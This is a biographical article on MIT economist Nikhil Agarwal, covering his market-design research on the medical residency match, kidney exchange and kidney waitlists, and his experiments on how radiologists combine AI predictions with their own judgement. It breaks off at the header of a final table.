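# Nikhil Agarwal: an economist's work on matching markets and on human-AI decisions

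## Career and the field of market design

Nikhil Agarwal is an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who works on market design, the branch of economics that studies and reforms the rules that markets and other allocation systems use to assign things to people. He is known for measuring how well markets without prices work, including the system that assigns new doctors to American hospitals and the exchanges through which kidney patients swap donors. Since 2022 he has also run experiments on how people use predictions from artificial intelligence, first with radiologists and then with members of the public checking facts online.

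### Markets without prices

In a textbook market, the price moves until the number of people willing to pay it equals the number of units for sale. Some important goods are allocated in other ways. Colleges do not keep raising tuition until just enough applicants remain, and a new doctor cannot buy a place at a preferred hospital. Both examples come from Marketplace's *An algorithm that matches kidney patients and donors* (2015), about the work of the Stanford economist Alvin Roth. Public school districts do not charge for seats, and US law forbids the sale of kidneys. "There are all these different important markets where we do not allow prices," Agarwal told MIT News for a 2019 profile, *Optimizing kidney donation and other markets without money*.

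When prices don't decide who gets what, a rule must do so, such as a queue, a lottery, a priority score, or a computation on ranked lists. For example, new American doctors and hospital training programmes, known as residencies, rank each other, and a national clearinghouse called the match computes an assignment from the rankings.

Economists first judge such an assignment by whether it is stable, meaning that no doctor and programme would both prefer each other to the match they got. Suppose two doctors, Ana and Ben, both prefer City Hospital to Valley Hospital, each hospital has one place, and City prefers Ana. If the clearinghouse sends Ben to City and Ana to Valley, the match is unstable, because Ana and City would both gain by ignoring the result and signing with each other. If it sends Ana to City and Ben to Valley, Ben would still prefer City, but City would not give up Ana for him,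 so the match is stable.

Market designers also do practical work. Roth (2018) wrote that economists who understand how markets function can sometimes help build new marketplaces or repair broken ones. This work requires more than theory, because a proof can establish that a procedure always produces a stable match, but not how much the doctors value the places they get or how many more patients would receive a kidney under a different rule. Agarwal has spent most of his career on these quantitative questions.

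### Education and posts

Agarwal earned a BA in economics and mathematics at Brandeis University in 2008 and went straight to Harvard for a doctorate, by his own account without a clear idea of what he wanted to study. There he met Roth, whose work had helped create new ways of assigning pupils to schools and who would receive the Nobel prize in economics in 2012. His other advisers were Susan Athey, then at Harvard and now at Stanford, Ariel Pakes of Harvard, and Parag Pathak of MIT. "Initially I was training as a theorist," he told MIT News. He turned to data because he saw many open questions on which nobody had numbers, and he credits Pakes with showing him what data can teach when combined with theory.

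Agarwal finished his doctorate in 2013, spent a year as a postdoctoral associate at the Cowles Foundation, an economics research institute at Yale, and joined MIT as an assistant professor in 2014. The later dates come from his December 2025 curriculum vitae, *Nikhil Agarwal* (Agarwal, 2025). He visited Stanford in 2016–17, gained tenure at MIT in 2019, became a full professor in 2022 and has held the Paul A. Samuelson chair since 2025. He joined the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private American organisation that links economists across universities, as a faculty research fellow in 2014 and became a research associate there in 2019. He has been an associate editor of *Econometrica*, a leading economics journal, since 2024.

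He also co-directs Blueprint Labs, an MIT research group that works on education, health care and labour markets. Joshua Angrist, David Autor and Pathak, all MIT professors, founded the group in 2011 as the School Effectiveness and Inequality Initiative. It took its present name in 2021, when Agarwal became a co-director, according to its *Press Resources*.

In November 2025 the Infosys Science Foundation announced that Agarwal had won its economics prize. He was one of six winners across all disciplines, all under 40, according to Deccan Herald's *Six researchers under 40 honoured with Infosys Prize 2025*. In Infosys Prize's *Nikhil Agarwal*, the jury, chaired by the economist Kaushik Basu, credited him with methods for studying real allocation systems, including school choice, medical residency and kidney exchange, and with turning "a once-theoretical field into one grounded in data and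 policy relevance". It also emphasised the range of skills this work requires, from analysing strategic behaviour to using statistics to infer causes from observed outcomes. The jury's reasons all concern market design and do not mention AI.

In 2026 Agarwal kept his chair and his post at Blueprint Labs and had a larger part in organising research on AI in medicine. Blueprint Labs names him in its current biography, *Nikhil Agarwal*, as co-director of an NBER network on the use of AI in health care, a role he did not list in December 2025. The US National Institutes of Health fund the network and also supported a conference on the subject, which the NBER scheduled for 7–8 May 2026 with Agarwal and Kevin Schulman of Stanford as organisers. In its call for papers, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, the NBER invited work on administrative costs, productivity, support for medical decisions,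 and regulation.

### Inferring preferences and simulating other rules

Two methods recur in Agarwal's papers. One is to infer what people want from a record of their choices, then calculate what would happen to them under a different rule.

School choice gives a plain example. A family lives one kilometre from school A and four kilometres from school B, and ranks B first. If the ranking is sincere, whatever B offers is worth more to this family than three kilometres of extra travel. A single family reveals little. With thousands of families at different distances from the same schools, a researcher can estimate how far people will travel for, say, better examination results. A simple version of the model gives family *i* a value for school *j* of

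*u*(*i*, *j*) = *β* × *q*(*j*) − *d*(*i*, *j*) + *e*(*i*, *j*)

Here *q* is the school's measured quality, *d* is distance in kilometres, and *e* stands for tastes that the data do not record. The number *β* is the distance families will travel for one more unit of quality. The researcher looks for the value of *β* that best accounts for the lists families submitted.

The second step is to compute the counterfactual, the outcome under a rule that was not in force. The researcher keeps the estimated preferences but changes the rule, for instance from priority for those who live nearest to a lottery. The researcher then computes who would attend which school and compares the average of *u* under the two rules. Because *u* is measured in kilometres, the difference is how much closer to home a school would have to be to benefit the average family as much as the new rule does.

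Inferring a family's preferences from its ranked list of schools can go wrong because the list is not always sincere. Under some rules, a family that misses its first choice also loses its chance at a good second choice, so a cautious family ranks a safe school first. Agarwal and the economist Paulo Somaini addressed this problem in *Demand Analysis using Strategic Reports* (*Econometrica*, 2018). Their method treats each possible list as a set of odds. One list might give the family a 30 per cent chance at school B and a poor school otherwise, while another makes school A nearly certain. The family's choice between the two lists gives information about its preferences, even if neither list states them truthfully. The method also assumes that families have a fair idea of the odds.

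Another weakness, which is harder to remove, is that the calculation assumes that people's preferences stay the same when the rules change and that the model has the right form. Usually nobody can check these assumptions, because the alternative rule exists only in the simulation. The best-known estimate from Agarwal's kidney research depends on them. Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues (2019), in *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange*, estimated that fixing the market's failures could increase exchange transplants by 30 to 63 per cent. The figure describes a market that did not exist when they wrote, so its reliability depends on the model.

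### The Bayesian benchmark

The method above assumes that people know what they want and choose accordingly. Agarwal's other recurring tool, the Bayesian benchmark, tests whether they judge the evidence correctly. The benchmark is the belief someone would hold after combining all the available evidence by the rules of probability. The researcher compares it with what real people believe or do.

In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 10 have a lung condition. An AI tool flags 8 of those 10 and wrongly flags 18 of the 90 healthy patients, so 8 of the 26 flagged patients are ill. A doctor who knows only that the tool flagged a patient should therefore put the chance of illness at about 31 per cent. An estimate of 80 per cent gives the flag too much weight, and one near the original 10 per cent gives it too little.

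The benchmark also provides a simple test. Someone who reasons correctly can disregard new evidence, so extra evidence cannot make their decisions worse on average. If doctors do worse on some kinds of case when they see an AI's prediction, they are misusing it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) use this reasoning in their study of radiologists, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They do not try to determine whether a departure from the benchmark means that a radiologist combines evidence badly, or combines it well but has a mistaken idea of how good the AI is.

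The benchmark applies only to questions that have a right answer and evidence that researchers can express as a probability. Reading a chest X-ray and judging whether a statement is true both qualify, but drafting a letter with a chatbot does not. Alex Moehring, Agarwal's co-author on both AI studies, said in an interview with Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, that generative AI has no equally natural standard, which makes it harder to judge whether people use such tools well. Agarwal's main results on AI therefore concern prediction tools that assign probabilities, not how people write or program with a chatbot.

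### The move into AI research

MIT's ethics committee approved the first radiology trial, in *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence*, on 5 February 2021, so planning was under way by then. The approval date comes from the trial's entry in a public registry where economists file plans for their experiments (Agarwal, 2022). The researchers registered the trial on 13 January 2022 and ran it from that month until May.

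Funding for the project arrived at about the same time. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, an American funder of science, gave $499,640 through a grant that Agarwal dates from 2022 to 2025. J-PAL North America, a centre that supports randomised trials, funded the project in its January 2022 round, according to J-PAL's *Combining Radiological Expertise with Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Diagnostic Imaging*. The team released its results in July 2023 as an NBER working paper, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, and has revised the paper since, most recently in August 2026. *Econometrica* had asked for a revised version by the end of 2025.

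Agarwal wrote that paper with three coauthors. Tobias Salz, an economist in Agarwal's department, shared the Sloan grant. Pranav Rajpurkar works on biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School. Moehring received his doctorate from MIT's business school in 2024, with Agarwal among his advisers, then moved to Purdue University and later to the Wharton School in Philadelphia. The radiologists in the experiment gained nothing on average from the AI's predictions, which led to the question of when a person should see a prediction at all.

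For the fact-checking study, Agarwal and Moehring worked with Alexander Wolitzky, another MIT economist. The trial ran from 10 July to 30 September 2024, according to its registry entry, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025). The first version of the resulting paper, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, appeared in April 2025. The same Sloan grant supported it, and the economists thank Salz for early discussions, so the second project grew at least partly out of the first. It also eased the old difficulty with counterfactuals, because the three economists predicted how several rules for dividing work between people and AI would perform and then tested those rules on real participants.

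Agarwal's personal reasons for taking up AI are undocumented, but the Sloan Foundation stated the purpose of the project it funded. Its 2022 grant, *To investigate how humans and machines collaborate on making decisions*, was for studying how people combine their own contextual information or intuition with a machine's predictions, starting with X-rays and with possible uses in finance and corporate operations. A change in his Blueprint Labs biography offers a hint about his own reasons. An older version described his subject as "the design of markets" and did not mention AI, while the current one describes it as "the design of economic decision-environments and markets", with human-AI collaboration as "a growing strand".

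Any closer link between the two fields is an inference, though a reasonable one. Both of the main AI papers carry D47, the code for market design in the index economists use to classify their papers. The likely connection is that a hospital with an AI tool also faces an allocation problem without prices. It has to send each X-ray to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone, or to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. A designer can estimate how each arrangement performs and then search for the best rule. But the papers also carry codes for experiments and for learning and beliefs, and a simpler explanation may matter as much. Agarwal had studied health care for years, and radiology was the standard example in arguments about whether AI would replace experts.

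Agarwal continued his market design research, including his work on kidneys, while studying AI. Of the 19 publications he listed in December 2025, two are about AI help for radiologists, both from 2024. Two of his three working papers are also about AI. *Econometrica* published his study of how the United States allocates kidneys from deceased donors in its March 2025 issue. A paper with Somaini on the dialysis market was forthcoming in the *Review of Economic Studies*. Another forthcoming paper, written with a group that includes Somaini and the kidney-exchange researcher Itai Ashlagi, combines both subjects by using machine learning to assess donated kidneys that are hard to place.

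## Residency places and kidneys: measuring markets without prices

### The lawsuit over residents' pay

In 2010 medical residents in the United States earned about $47,000 a year on average. Physician assistants, who do comparable work without going to medical school, had a median salary of $86,000. In 2002 a group of former residents had sued over residents' low pay, which they blamed on the match. Agarwal's first major paper examines their claim.

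According to Microeconomic Insights' *Does the medical residency match lower salaries for residents?*, hospitals adopted a clearinghouse in the 1950s because competition for scarce interns had led some hospitals to make offers two years in advance. Residents do not bargain over pay in this system because programmes set salaries before anyone submits a ranking, and the match commits each resident to a single programme. The plaintiffs argued that in an ordinary labour market residents could use competing offers to raise their pay to the value of their work. Their expert, the economist Orley Ashenfelter, approximated that value using the pay of physician assistants, nurse practitioners and newly qualified physicians.

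The courts never settled whether the plaintiffs were right. In February 2004 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of the case, which meant only that the plaintiffs had alleged enough for it to proceed. In April Congress added a clause to a pensions bill, exempting the match from antitrust law and barring its use as evidence in antitrust cases. The judge dismissed the suit in August. This chronology comes from *Medical Mis-Match* (2026), a House Judiciary Committee staff report that argues for repealing the exemption.

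Roth and the economist Muriel Niederle had already studied medical fellowships, the specialist posts that follow residency, and found no link between low pay and the use of a match. But they had not explained why pay would stay low without one.

### Inferring preferences from final assignments

To predict what residents would earn in a free market, an economist needs to know how much pay they would give up for a better programme. Residents' rankings of programmes would help show this, but the match keeps them confidential. *An Empirical Model of the Medical Match* (Agarwal, 2015) uses only records of where residents ended up. The data cover family medicine, the second-largest specialty, from 2003 to 2011. About 430 programmes and 3,000 new residents took part each year, and a typical programme had about eight first-year places.

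Final assignments are hard to interpret because they depend on the preferences of both residents and programmes. Suppose 50 of 100 residents attended prestigious medical schools, and 30 of those 50 train at large hospitals and the other 20 at small ones. This could happen if programmes care a great deal about prestige, so these graduates can go where they like, and 20 of them prefer small hospitals. It could also happen if nearly everyone wants a large hospital but programmes care little about prestige, so 20 of these graduates lose places at large hospitals to other residents.

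Agarwal separated the two by looking at residents who share a programme. In a stable match, these residents must be about equally attractive to programmes. Otherwise the programme could replace the weaker resident with a better one, or the stronger resident could move to a better programme. Colleagues will therefore tend to come from similar schools if programmes care about prestige, and from all kinds of schools if they don't. In MIT News' *Is the medical match fair?*, Agarwal said the analysis can proceed once you figure out the programmes' side of the market.

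In the records, about 96 per cent of the variation in residents' gender lies within programmes, so gender seems to have little to do with which programme a resident joins. The share is only 72 per cent for the typical admission test score at a resident's medical school, so programmes differ noticeably in the schools they recruit from.

Agarwal simulated the market to turn these patterns into estimates of what residents and programmes value. The computer starts with a guess at what each side values and ranks the residents by skill. From the most skilled down, each resident takes their favourite programme among those with places left. The computer then compares the simulated assignments with the real ones and adjusts the guess until the two match as closely as possible. The model also predicted well in the 2011–12 data, which Agarwal did not look at until he had finished his estimates.

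Because pay differs between programmes, Agarwal can use the model to measure residents' other preferences in dollars. For example, a typical resident would give up about $10,000 a year to train in the state where they attended medical school.

### Implicit tuition

An invented example shows how such preferences can lower pay even when everyone is free to bargain. Programmes A and B have one place each. Two residents, Carla and Dev, would each produce $80,000 of work a year at either programme. To both of them, a year's training at A is worth $20,000 more than a year at B.

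B is willing to pay up to $80,000 for a resident, and A has to offer only $60,000 to be equally attractive. If Carla takes the place at A and asks for $65,000, A can hire Dev instead, who would leave an $80,000 job at B for anything above $60,000 at A. A therefore keeps $20,000 of the value of Carla's work. This $20,000 is the implicit tuition, the pay that residents give up to train at a programme they value.

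In the version of the model where all residents agree on which programmes are best, the most a resident can earn at programme *k* is

*w*(*k*) = *f* − *a* × *q*(*k*)

Here *f* is the value of the resident's work after training costs, *q*(*k*) is how much better the training is than at the least desirable programme, and *a* is the pay residents would give up for one more unit of quality. Agarwal proved that if residents' work is worth more at better programmes, then in any competitive outcome residents are paid at least *a* × *q*(*k*) less than their work is worth.

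The result depends on good programmes being scarce. If new programmes as good as A could open freely, they would compete for Carla and Dev until A's advantage disappeared. Accreditation rules prevent this by limiting how many residents a programme may take and setting minimum standards for staff and facilities.

Agarwal estimated the average implicit tuition with four versions of the model:

| Version of the model | Average implicit tuition | Standard error |
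|---|---|---|
| Residents' tastes differ mainly by location | $22,600 | $3,500 |
| Tastes also differ for research, hospital size and case mix | $23,800 | $5,500 |
| First version, corrected for unrecorded quality | $43,500 | $13,700 |
| Second version, corrected for unrecorded quality | $119,600 | not computed |

The correction deals with good programmes that also pay well. If the data do not record what makes them good, residents appear to choose them for the pay, and the model understates how much pay they would give up for training. Agarwal needed differences in pay that were unrelated to a programme's quality. He found them in Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme, which pays hospitals for training at rates based on their accounts from 1984. Programmes tend to follow their neighbours' pay, so the rates that neighbouring hospitals receive affect a programme's salaries without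 changing its quality.

This link turned out to be weak, and the corrected figures are imprecise. In the last version, the effect of pay on residents' choices was not statistically different from zero, so the $119,600 means little. Agarwal preferred the second version, which produced his average figure of at least $23,000. Implicit tuition in that version varies widely, from under $3,000 at the fifth percentile to about $55,000 at the ninety-fifth.

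### How far this answers the lawsuit

The gap between residents and physician assistants was about $40,000, so an implicit tuition of $23,000 accounts for more than half of it. If a resident's work was worth the $86,000 that a physician assistant earned, pay under free bargaining would have averaged about $63,000 at most. This contradicts the plaintiffs' claim that competition would close the gap. But $63,000 is $16,000 more than residents earned, and the match might explain some of that difference. An implicit tuition of $43,500 would cover the whole gap. The paper is therefore stronger evidence that pay would stay low without the match than that the match has no effect on pay.

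The calculation also assumes that all programmes rank residents in the same order. Agarwal based this on conversations with administrators, who described a "pecking order" of applicants. But a programme may have a particular use for one resident, who would be harder to replace and could bargain for higher pay. Simulations suggested that moderate departures from the assumption would not greatly change the estimates of residents' preferences, but the implicit tuition also depends on the assumption.

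Pay varied little in the data, with a standard deviation of about $3,000, so the model must extrapolate to predict how residents would respond to differences of $20,000 or more. Family medicine also accounts for only about one resident in eight. In more competitive specialties, residents may give up more for a place, but their work may also be worth more to the hospital.

The dispute has since returned to Congress. According to the House Judiciary Committee, first-year residents earned an average of $66,712 in 2024, while physician assistants had a median salary of $133,260. Residents earned about 50 per cent as much, down from 55 per cent in 2010. The committee's staff also treat uniform pay as a sign of suppressed competition, because more than 95 per cent of hospitals pay all their new residents the same. Implicit tuition does not explain this uniformity. In Agarwal's model, bargaining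 would produce different salaries for different programmes and residents, so ending the match could change who earns what even if average pay stayed low.

At a House hearing in May 2025, critics argued that the match restricts residents' pay and mobility, while defenders warned of disorder and inequity without it, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' (AAMC) *House Judiciary Subcommittee Reviews Medical Residency Match Antitrust Exemption*. The AAMC was a defendant in the 2002 suit. The National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), which runs the match, replied in a December letter that the inquiry rested on "significant misunderstandings" (NRMP, 2025). It maintains that repealing the exemption would not solve the problems Congress has raised.

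On 16 April 2026 Senator Mike Lee introduced a bill to repeal the exemption, a companion to one already before the House. The bill would leave the match in place but expose it to antitrust suits, according to the Office of Senator Mike Lee's *Lee Introduces Restoring Rights of Medical Residents Act* (2026). The Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee the same day. As of June, that was the last action listed in Congress Docket's *Restoring Rights of Medical Residents Act* (2026), an unofficial tracker. If the bill became law, a court could consider the question that the 2004 dismissal left open.

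### Swaps, chains and the size of the pool

The main difficulty in kidney exchange is biological. A kidney must be compatible with the patient's blood type, and the patient must not already have antibodies against the donor's tissue. Patients with blood type O can receive kidneys only from type O donors, while type A patients can receive them from type A or O donors.

Suppose Maria has type O and her brother, who is willing to donate, has type A. Tom has type A and his wife has type O, but he has antibodies against her tissue. If neither patient has antibodies against the other's donor, Tom's wife can give to Maria and Maria's brother can give to Tom. Surgeons do all the operations in a swap at the same time, so that no donor can back out after the other has given a kidney. For practical reasons, swaps rarely involve more than three pairs.

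A chain starts with an altruistic donor, who gives a kidney to a stranger. The recipient's own willing donor then gives to the next patient, and so on. Since each patient receives a kidney before their donor gives one, the operations do not have to happen at the same time. Most chains at the National Kidney Registry, the largest American exchange platform, produced four or five transplants. Agarwal and colleagues found that chains came to account for about 90 per cent of the registry's transplants.

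A larger pool offers more possible partners for each pair, which matters most for patients whose antibodies rule out most donors. Using a simulation of the registry, the economists estimated how many transplants each donor would make possible in pools of different sizes:

| Pool | Donors joining per year | Transplants per donor |
|---|---|---|
| Median hospital | 9 | 0.16 |
| Hospital at the 90th percentile | 27 | 0.29 |
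| Largest single-hospital programme | 109 | 0.42 |
| National Kidney Registry | over 500 | 0.51 |
| A pool twice the registry's size | over 1,000 | 0.55 |

The gains level off at about the registry's size, so two or three national platforms could serve the country almost as well as one. Between 2008 and 2014, however, 62 per cent of exchange transplants took place within individual hospitals, outside the three national platforms.

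### Why hospitals keep exchanges in-house

Hospitals often have good reasons to do this. A hospital might have two pairs like Tom and his wife, whose donors have the scarce type O. It can swap the donors between the two patients and be sure of two transplants. If it submits both pairs to the registry, each patient has about an 80 per cent chance of a match, so the hospital can expect only about 1.6 transplants.

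Patients as a whole do better when the hospital submits these pairs to the registry. Each pair can help an O patient like Maria, and Agarwal and colleagues estimated that submitting two of them would add just under three transplants there. A hospital that withholds the pairs does the best it can for its own patients, but fewer people get kidneys. This is the first of the paper's two market failures. Platforms reward a hospital with the chance that its patient gets a kidney, when they should reward it for the extra transplants its submission makes possible.

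The second failure is that hospitals bear most of the cost of taking part but count only some of the benefit. Platforms charge fees and require extra tests and administration. A transplant is worth about $1.1 million to society, mostly in longer and healthier life, but brings the hospital only $100,000 to $160,000 in revenue, before its costs. If a submission costs the hospital $10,000 and the hospital values a transplant at $50,000, the cost is a fifth of the transplant's value to the hospital but less than a hundredth of its value to society.

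The records support both explanations. In exchanges within hospitals, 22.8 per cent of type O donors' kidneys went to patients of other blood types, compared with 6.5 per cent at the registry. Almost none of those hospital patients had antibodies that might have justified using an O kidney. Small hospitals have the fewest matches of their own and so the most to gain from a large pool, but they were the least likely to use the registry, which can be explained by the fixed costs of joining but not by concern for their own patients.

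### Points, subsidies and the missing transplants

Agarwal and colleagues proposed a points system to correct the rewards. A platform would credit a hospital with the number of transplants each submission was likely to add, and deduct a point whenever one of the hospital's patients received a kidney. No hospital's balance could fall below a set limit. The existing rules based the reward on a submission's chance of a match. An altruistic donor with type O adds about 1.74 transplants but has a 93 per cent chance of a match. A pair like Maria and her brother has about a 36 per cent chance, even though it adds almost no transplants because many such pairs already compete for the few O kidneys.

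Hospitals would use the points like a currency among themselves, and donors would not be paid. The scheme could disadvantage a hospital whose patients mostly come with hard-to-match donors, since it would use up points faster than it earned them. The economists acknowledged that a platform would have to consider whether the scheme was fair and settle practical details such as the minimum balance.

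Points alone cannot solve the cost problem, because a platform cannot hand out more transplants than it produces. The economists therefore also recommended that Medicare and private insurers reimburse hospitals for the costs of using a platform. The alternative is to make participation compulsory, as Britain, Canada and the Netherlands do with a single national programme. A mandate could backfire if it banned internal exchanges but could not force hospitals to submit their pairs, because a hospital with high costs might stop doing exchanges.

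The estimate of 30 to 63 per cent more transplants comes from the figures on pool size. The economists used the number of exchanges each hospital performed to infer how many donors it had, then calculated how many transplants those donors would have produced at the registry's rate. The median hospital, with nine donors a year, would perform between four and five transplants instead of between one and two. Across all 164 hospitals, the difference is about 500 transplants a year, or 63 per cent of the roughly 800 exchange transplants performed at the time. The lower figure of 240, or 30 per cent, is close to what they found when they counted only the 96 hospitals that did not use the registry.

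This method assumes that hospitals' patients and donors resemble the registry's and that hospitals match them equally well. When the economists changed the assumed mix of patients and donors, the estimate for all hospitals ranged from 432 to 645. The simulation benefited from the experience of Itai Ashlagi, one of the authors, who had written matching software for several platforms. But the economists had no records of how often proposed transplants fell through, so they chose rates that made the simulation's results resemble the registry's.

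The 30 to 63 per cent represents all the transplants lost to a fragmented market, and no single reform would necessarily recover all of them. The economists estimate that better rewards alone would add between 55 and 120 transplants a year, depending on how strongly hospitals respond. Most of the gain would have to come from subsidies or a mandate.

By the time the paper appeared in 2019, the registry was trying out a points system to attract easy-to-match patients and donors, though as far as Agarwal and his coauthors knew, it did not base the points on how many transplants each submission would add. Some private insurers had also started to cover the costs of using a platform, but neither change was a test of the full proposal.

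### Kidneys from deceased donors

Far more patients depend on the waiting list for kidneys from deceased donors. When the exchange paper appeared, about 13,000 people a year received such a kidney, while some 35,000 joined the list and 8,000 died or became too ill for surgery. A patient may refuse a kidney and wait for a better one, so the rules affect both who receives an offer and who accepts it. In *Equilibrium Allocations under Alternative Waitlist Designs* (2021), Agarwal and four coauthors estimated patients' preferences from these decisions in the New York area and designed a rule that would benefit patients as much as an 18 per cent increase in donors. In *Choices and Outcomes in Assignment Mechanisms* (2025), Agarwal, Hodgson and Somaini estimated that a transplant under the existing system adds about nine years of life on average, nearly two more than if kidneys went to patients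 at random. The best possible allocation would add about 14, but most of the extra years would come from giving kidneys to healthier patients, who would live longer than the others even without a transplant.

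## The radiology experiment: why AI help did not improve diagnosis

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether radiologists make fewer errors reading X-rays when they see an AI's prediction, then worked out which X-rays a hospital should leave to the AI. The August 2026 revision of their paper covers 227 radiologists, up from 180 in the 2023 version.

### Design of the experiment

The radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's hospital system. Most worked for teleradiology companies, which read scans remotely for hospitals, and 33 came from VinMec, a Vietnamese hospital group. They saw each X-ray in one of four ways: alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history contained the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI did not have this contextual information, which can resolve an ambiguous image.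 For example, a white patch on the lung may be fluid, pus or blood. A patient with a persistent cough probably has pneumonia, while the absence of a cough makes cancer more likely.

The AI was CheXpert, which Stanford researchers trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and published in 2019. Before they started, the radiologists studied 50 example X-rays with the AI's output and had to answer questions about the tool correctly. For each condition, they then used a slider to give the probability that the patient had it. Unless they had ruled the condition out, they also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity, in which something other than air fills part of the lung, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

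Radiologists differ widely in skill and are expensive to hire, so comparing one group that had the AI with another that did not would have required a very large budget. The economists instead compared each radiologist's readings with and without the AI, using three designs:

| Radiologists | Patients each | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 159 | 60 | 15 patients in each of the four conditions, no patient twice |
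| 33 | 60 | Every patient in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart |
| 35 | 50 | Every patient twice, first without the AI and then with it |

Having radiologists read the same case with and without the AI shows how it changed their view of a particular patient, but they may remember the case from the first reading. Showing each radiologist a patient only once avoids this problem but doesn't show that change. The two-week gap between sessions seems to have kept memory from affecting the results, since radiologists moved toward the AI's prediction when they could see it but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

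### The diagnostic standard

Most chest conditions have no definitive test, and where one exists, doctors order it only for some patients, partly based on what the radiologist recommends. The economists therefore asked five specialist chest radiologists at Mount Sinai in New York to read all 324 patient cases with their clinical histories. They counted a condition as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50 per cent. A radiologist's error is the difference between the probability they give and this diagnostic standard, which is 1 if the condition is present and 0 if it is absent. Someone who gives a 30 per cent chance to a condition that is present has an error of 0.7.

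The consensus of five specialists can be wrong. Agarwal and his coauthors accept this and use "accuracy" to mean agreement with that consensus. They argue that patients would probably benefit if diagnoses came closer to the pooled opinion of several experienced specialists, and that the US Food and Drug Administration often uses similar standards to evaluate medical AI.

Agarwal and his co-authors compared the AI with the radiologists using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the radiologist or AI gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has a condition than to one who does not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78 per cent of the radiologists.

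This result depends heavily on whose readings are used as the standard. When the economists used the participants' pooled readings instead of the Mount Sinai panel's, the AI beat only 43 to 48 per cent of the radiologists. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that the AI agreed with the panel more closely than most of the radiologists did.

### Effects of the AI and the clinical history

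When the radiologists could see the AI's prediction, they moved their own probability estimates closer to it, shrinking the gap by about 18 per cent. But their average error, which was 0.226 without help, did not fall. The estimated change was an increase of 0.003, too small to distinguish from zero.

Clinical history reduced error by 4.0 per cent, which suggests that radiologists have useful information that the AI lacks. But that figure depends on the standard used to measure error. The Mount Sinai specialists who set the standard had also read the histories, and the benefit disappeared when the standard came from participants who had seen only the X-rays. Histories may still be useful, because a standard set without them cannot measure the benefit of using them.

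The average effect of the AI also varied somewhat with the method of analysis. Among radiologists without the history, it ranged from a 3 per cent fall in error to a 9 per cent rise. The 3 per cent fall came when the economists used the specialists' average probability without rounding it to yes or no, and the 9 per cent rise came when they used the participants' readings of the X-rays alone.

The average effect was near zero because the AI helped in some cases and hurt in others. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave a condition a probability close to zero, but worse when the probability was in the middle of the range. Few patients had an AI prediction above 80 per cent, so the effect there is unclear. The AI also helped radiologists who were unsure on their own, but made those who were already confident that a condition was absent less accurate.

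By the Bayesian benchmark, extra evidence should not make any of these groups worse on average. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because the participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who originally read the same X-rays, and a chance to win $120 for accuracy made no significant difference.

### Automation neglect and signal dependence neglect

To find out what went wrong, the economists modelled how radiologists combine the AI's evidence with their own. The model uses odds: a 20 per cent chance of illness is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The strength of the AI's evidence is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a given AI score is among ill patients than among healthy ones. Correct reasoning multiplies the odds by this ratio, which is the same as adding their logarithms. The model allows each part to have its own weight:

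log-odds with AI help = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's score) + *d* × log-odds without AI help

Someone who reasons correctly has *b* = *d* = 1 and uses a likelihood ratio that counts only what the AI adds to their own evidence. A radiologist with *b* smaller than *d* gives the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own, which is called automation neglect. A radiologist who treats the two kinds of evidence as independent, even though they and the AI have looked at the same X-ray, shows signal dependence neglect.

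The economists estimated the model using data from the 68 radiologists who read the same patients with and without the AI. To measure how much the AI actually added, they used machine learning to predict the diagnostic standard from both the radiologist's unaided probabilities and the AI's. This step assumes that the reported probabilities capture everything the radiologist's evidence has in common with the AI's. Of the three versions they compared, the one with both errors described the radiologists best, with *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88.

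An invented example shows how the errors combine. Of 1,050 patients, 50 have pneumonia. All 50 have a shadow on the X-ray, but so do 200 of the 1,000 patients without pneumonia. A radiologist who sees the shadow should therefore put the chance of pneumonia at 50 in 250, or 20 per cent.

The AI gives a middling score to 20 of the patients with pneumonia (40 per cent) and to 100 of the others (10 per cent), so the score has a likelihood ratio of 4. If this evidence were independent of the shadow, it would raise the odds from 0.25 to 1, a 50 per cent chance. With the estimated weights, the radiologist's answer would be about 30 per cent:

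0.26 × log 4 + 0.88 × log 0.25 = −0.86, which is odds of 0.42

But suppose the AI is responding to the same shadow, and every patient with a middling score has that shadow. Of the 250 patients with a shadow, 120 have a middling score, and only 20 of those have pneumonia, so the correct estimate is about 17 per cent. Among patients with a shadow, a middling score is more common in those without pneumonia (50 per cent) than in those with it (40 per cent), so the correct likelihood ratio is 0.8. The radiologist should have lowered the estimate from 20 to 17 per cent but raised it to 30.

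Automation neglect alone would not cause this. A radiologist who used the correct ratio of 0.8 but gave it a weight of only 0.26 would move from 20 to 19 per cent, too small a change but in the right direction. Likewise, whenever the AI changes this radiologist's decision, someone who reasoned correctly would make the same change. To see why, let *h* be the radiologist's own log-odds, *a* the correct log likelihood ratio of the AI's score, *b* the weight the radiologist gives it, between 0 and 1, and *t* the level above which the radiologist recommends treatment. If *h* is below *t* but *h* + *b* × *a* is above it, then *a* must be positive, so *h* + *a* is even further above *t*.

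The proof requires *d* to be exactly 1, and the estimate is slightly lower, at 0.88. But when the economists simulated radiologists without signal dependence neglect, the AI helped at every level of its prediction. Only the version of the model with both errors reproduced the harm from middling predictions.

The economists then sorted the readings by comparing the AI's evidence taken on its own with what it really added to the radiologist's:

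| AI's evidence taken on its own | Share of readings | Actual change in error | Change under correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
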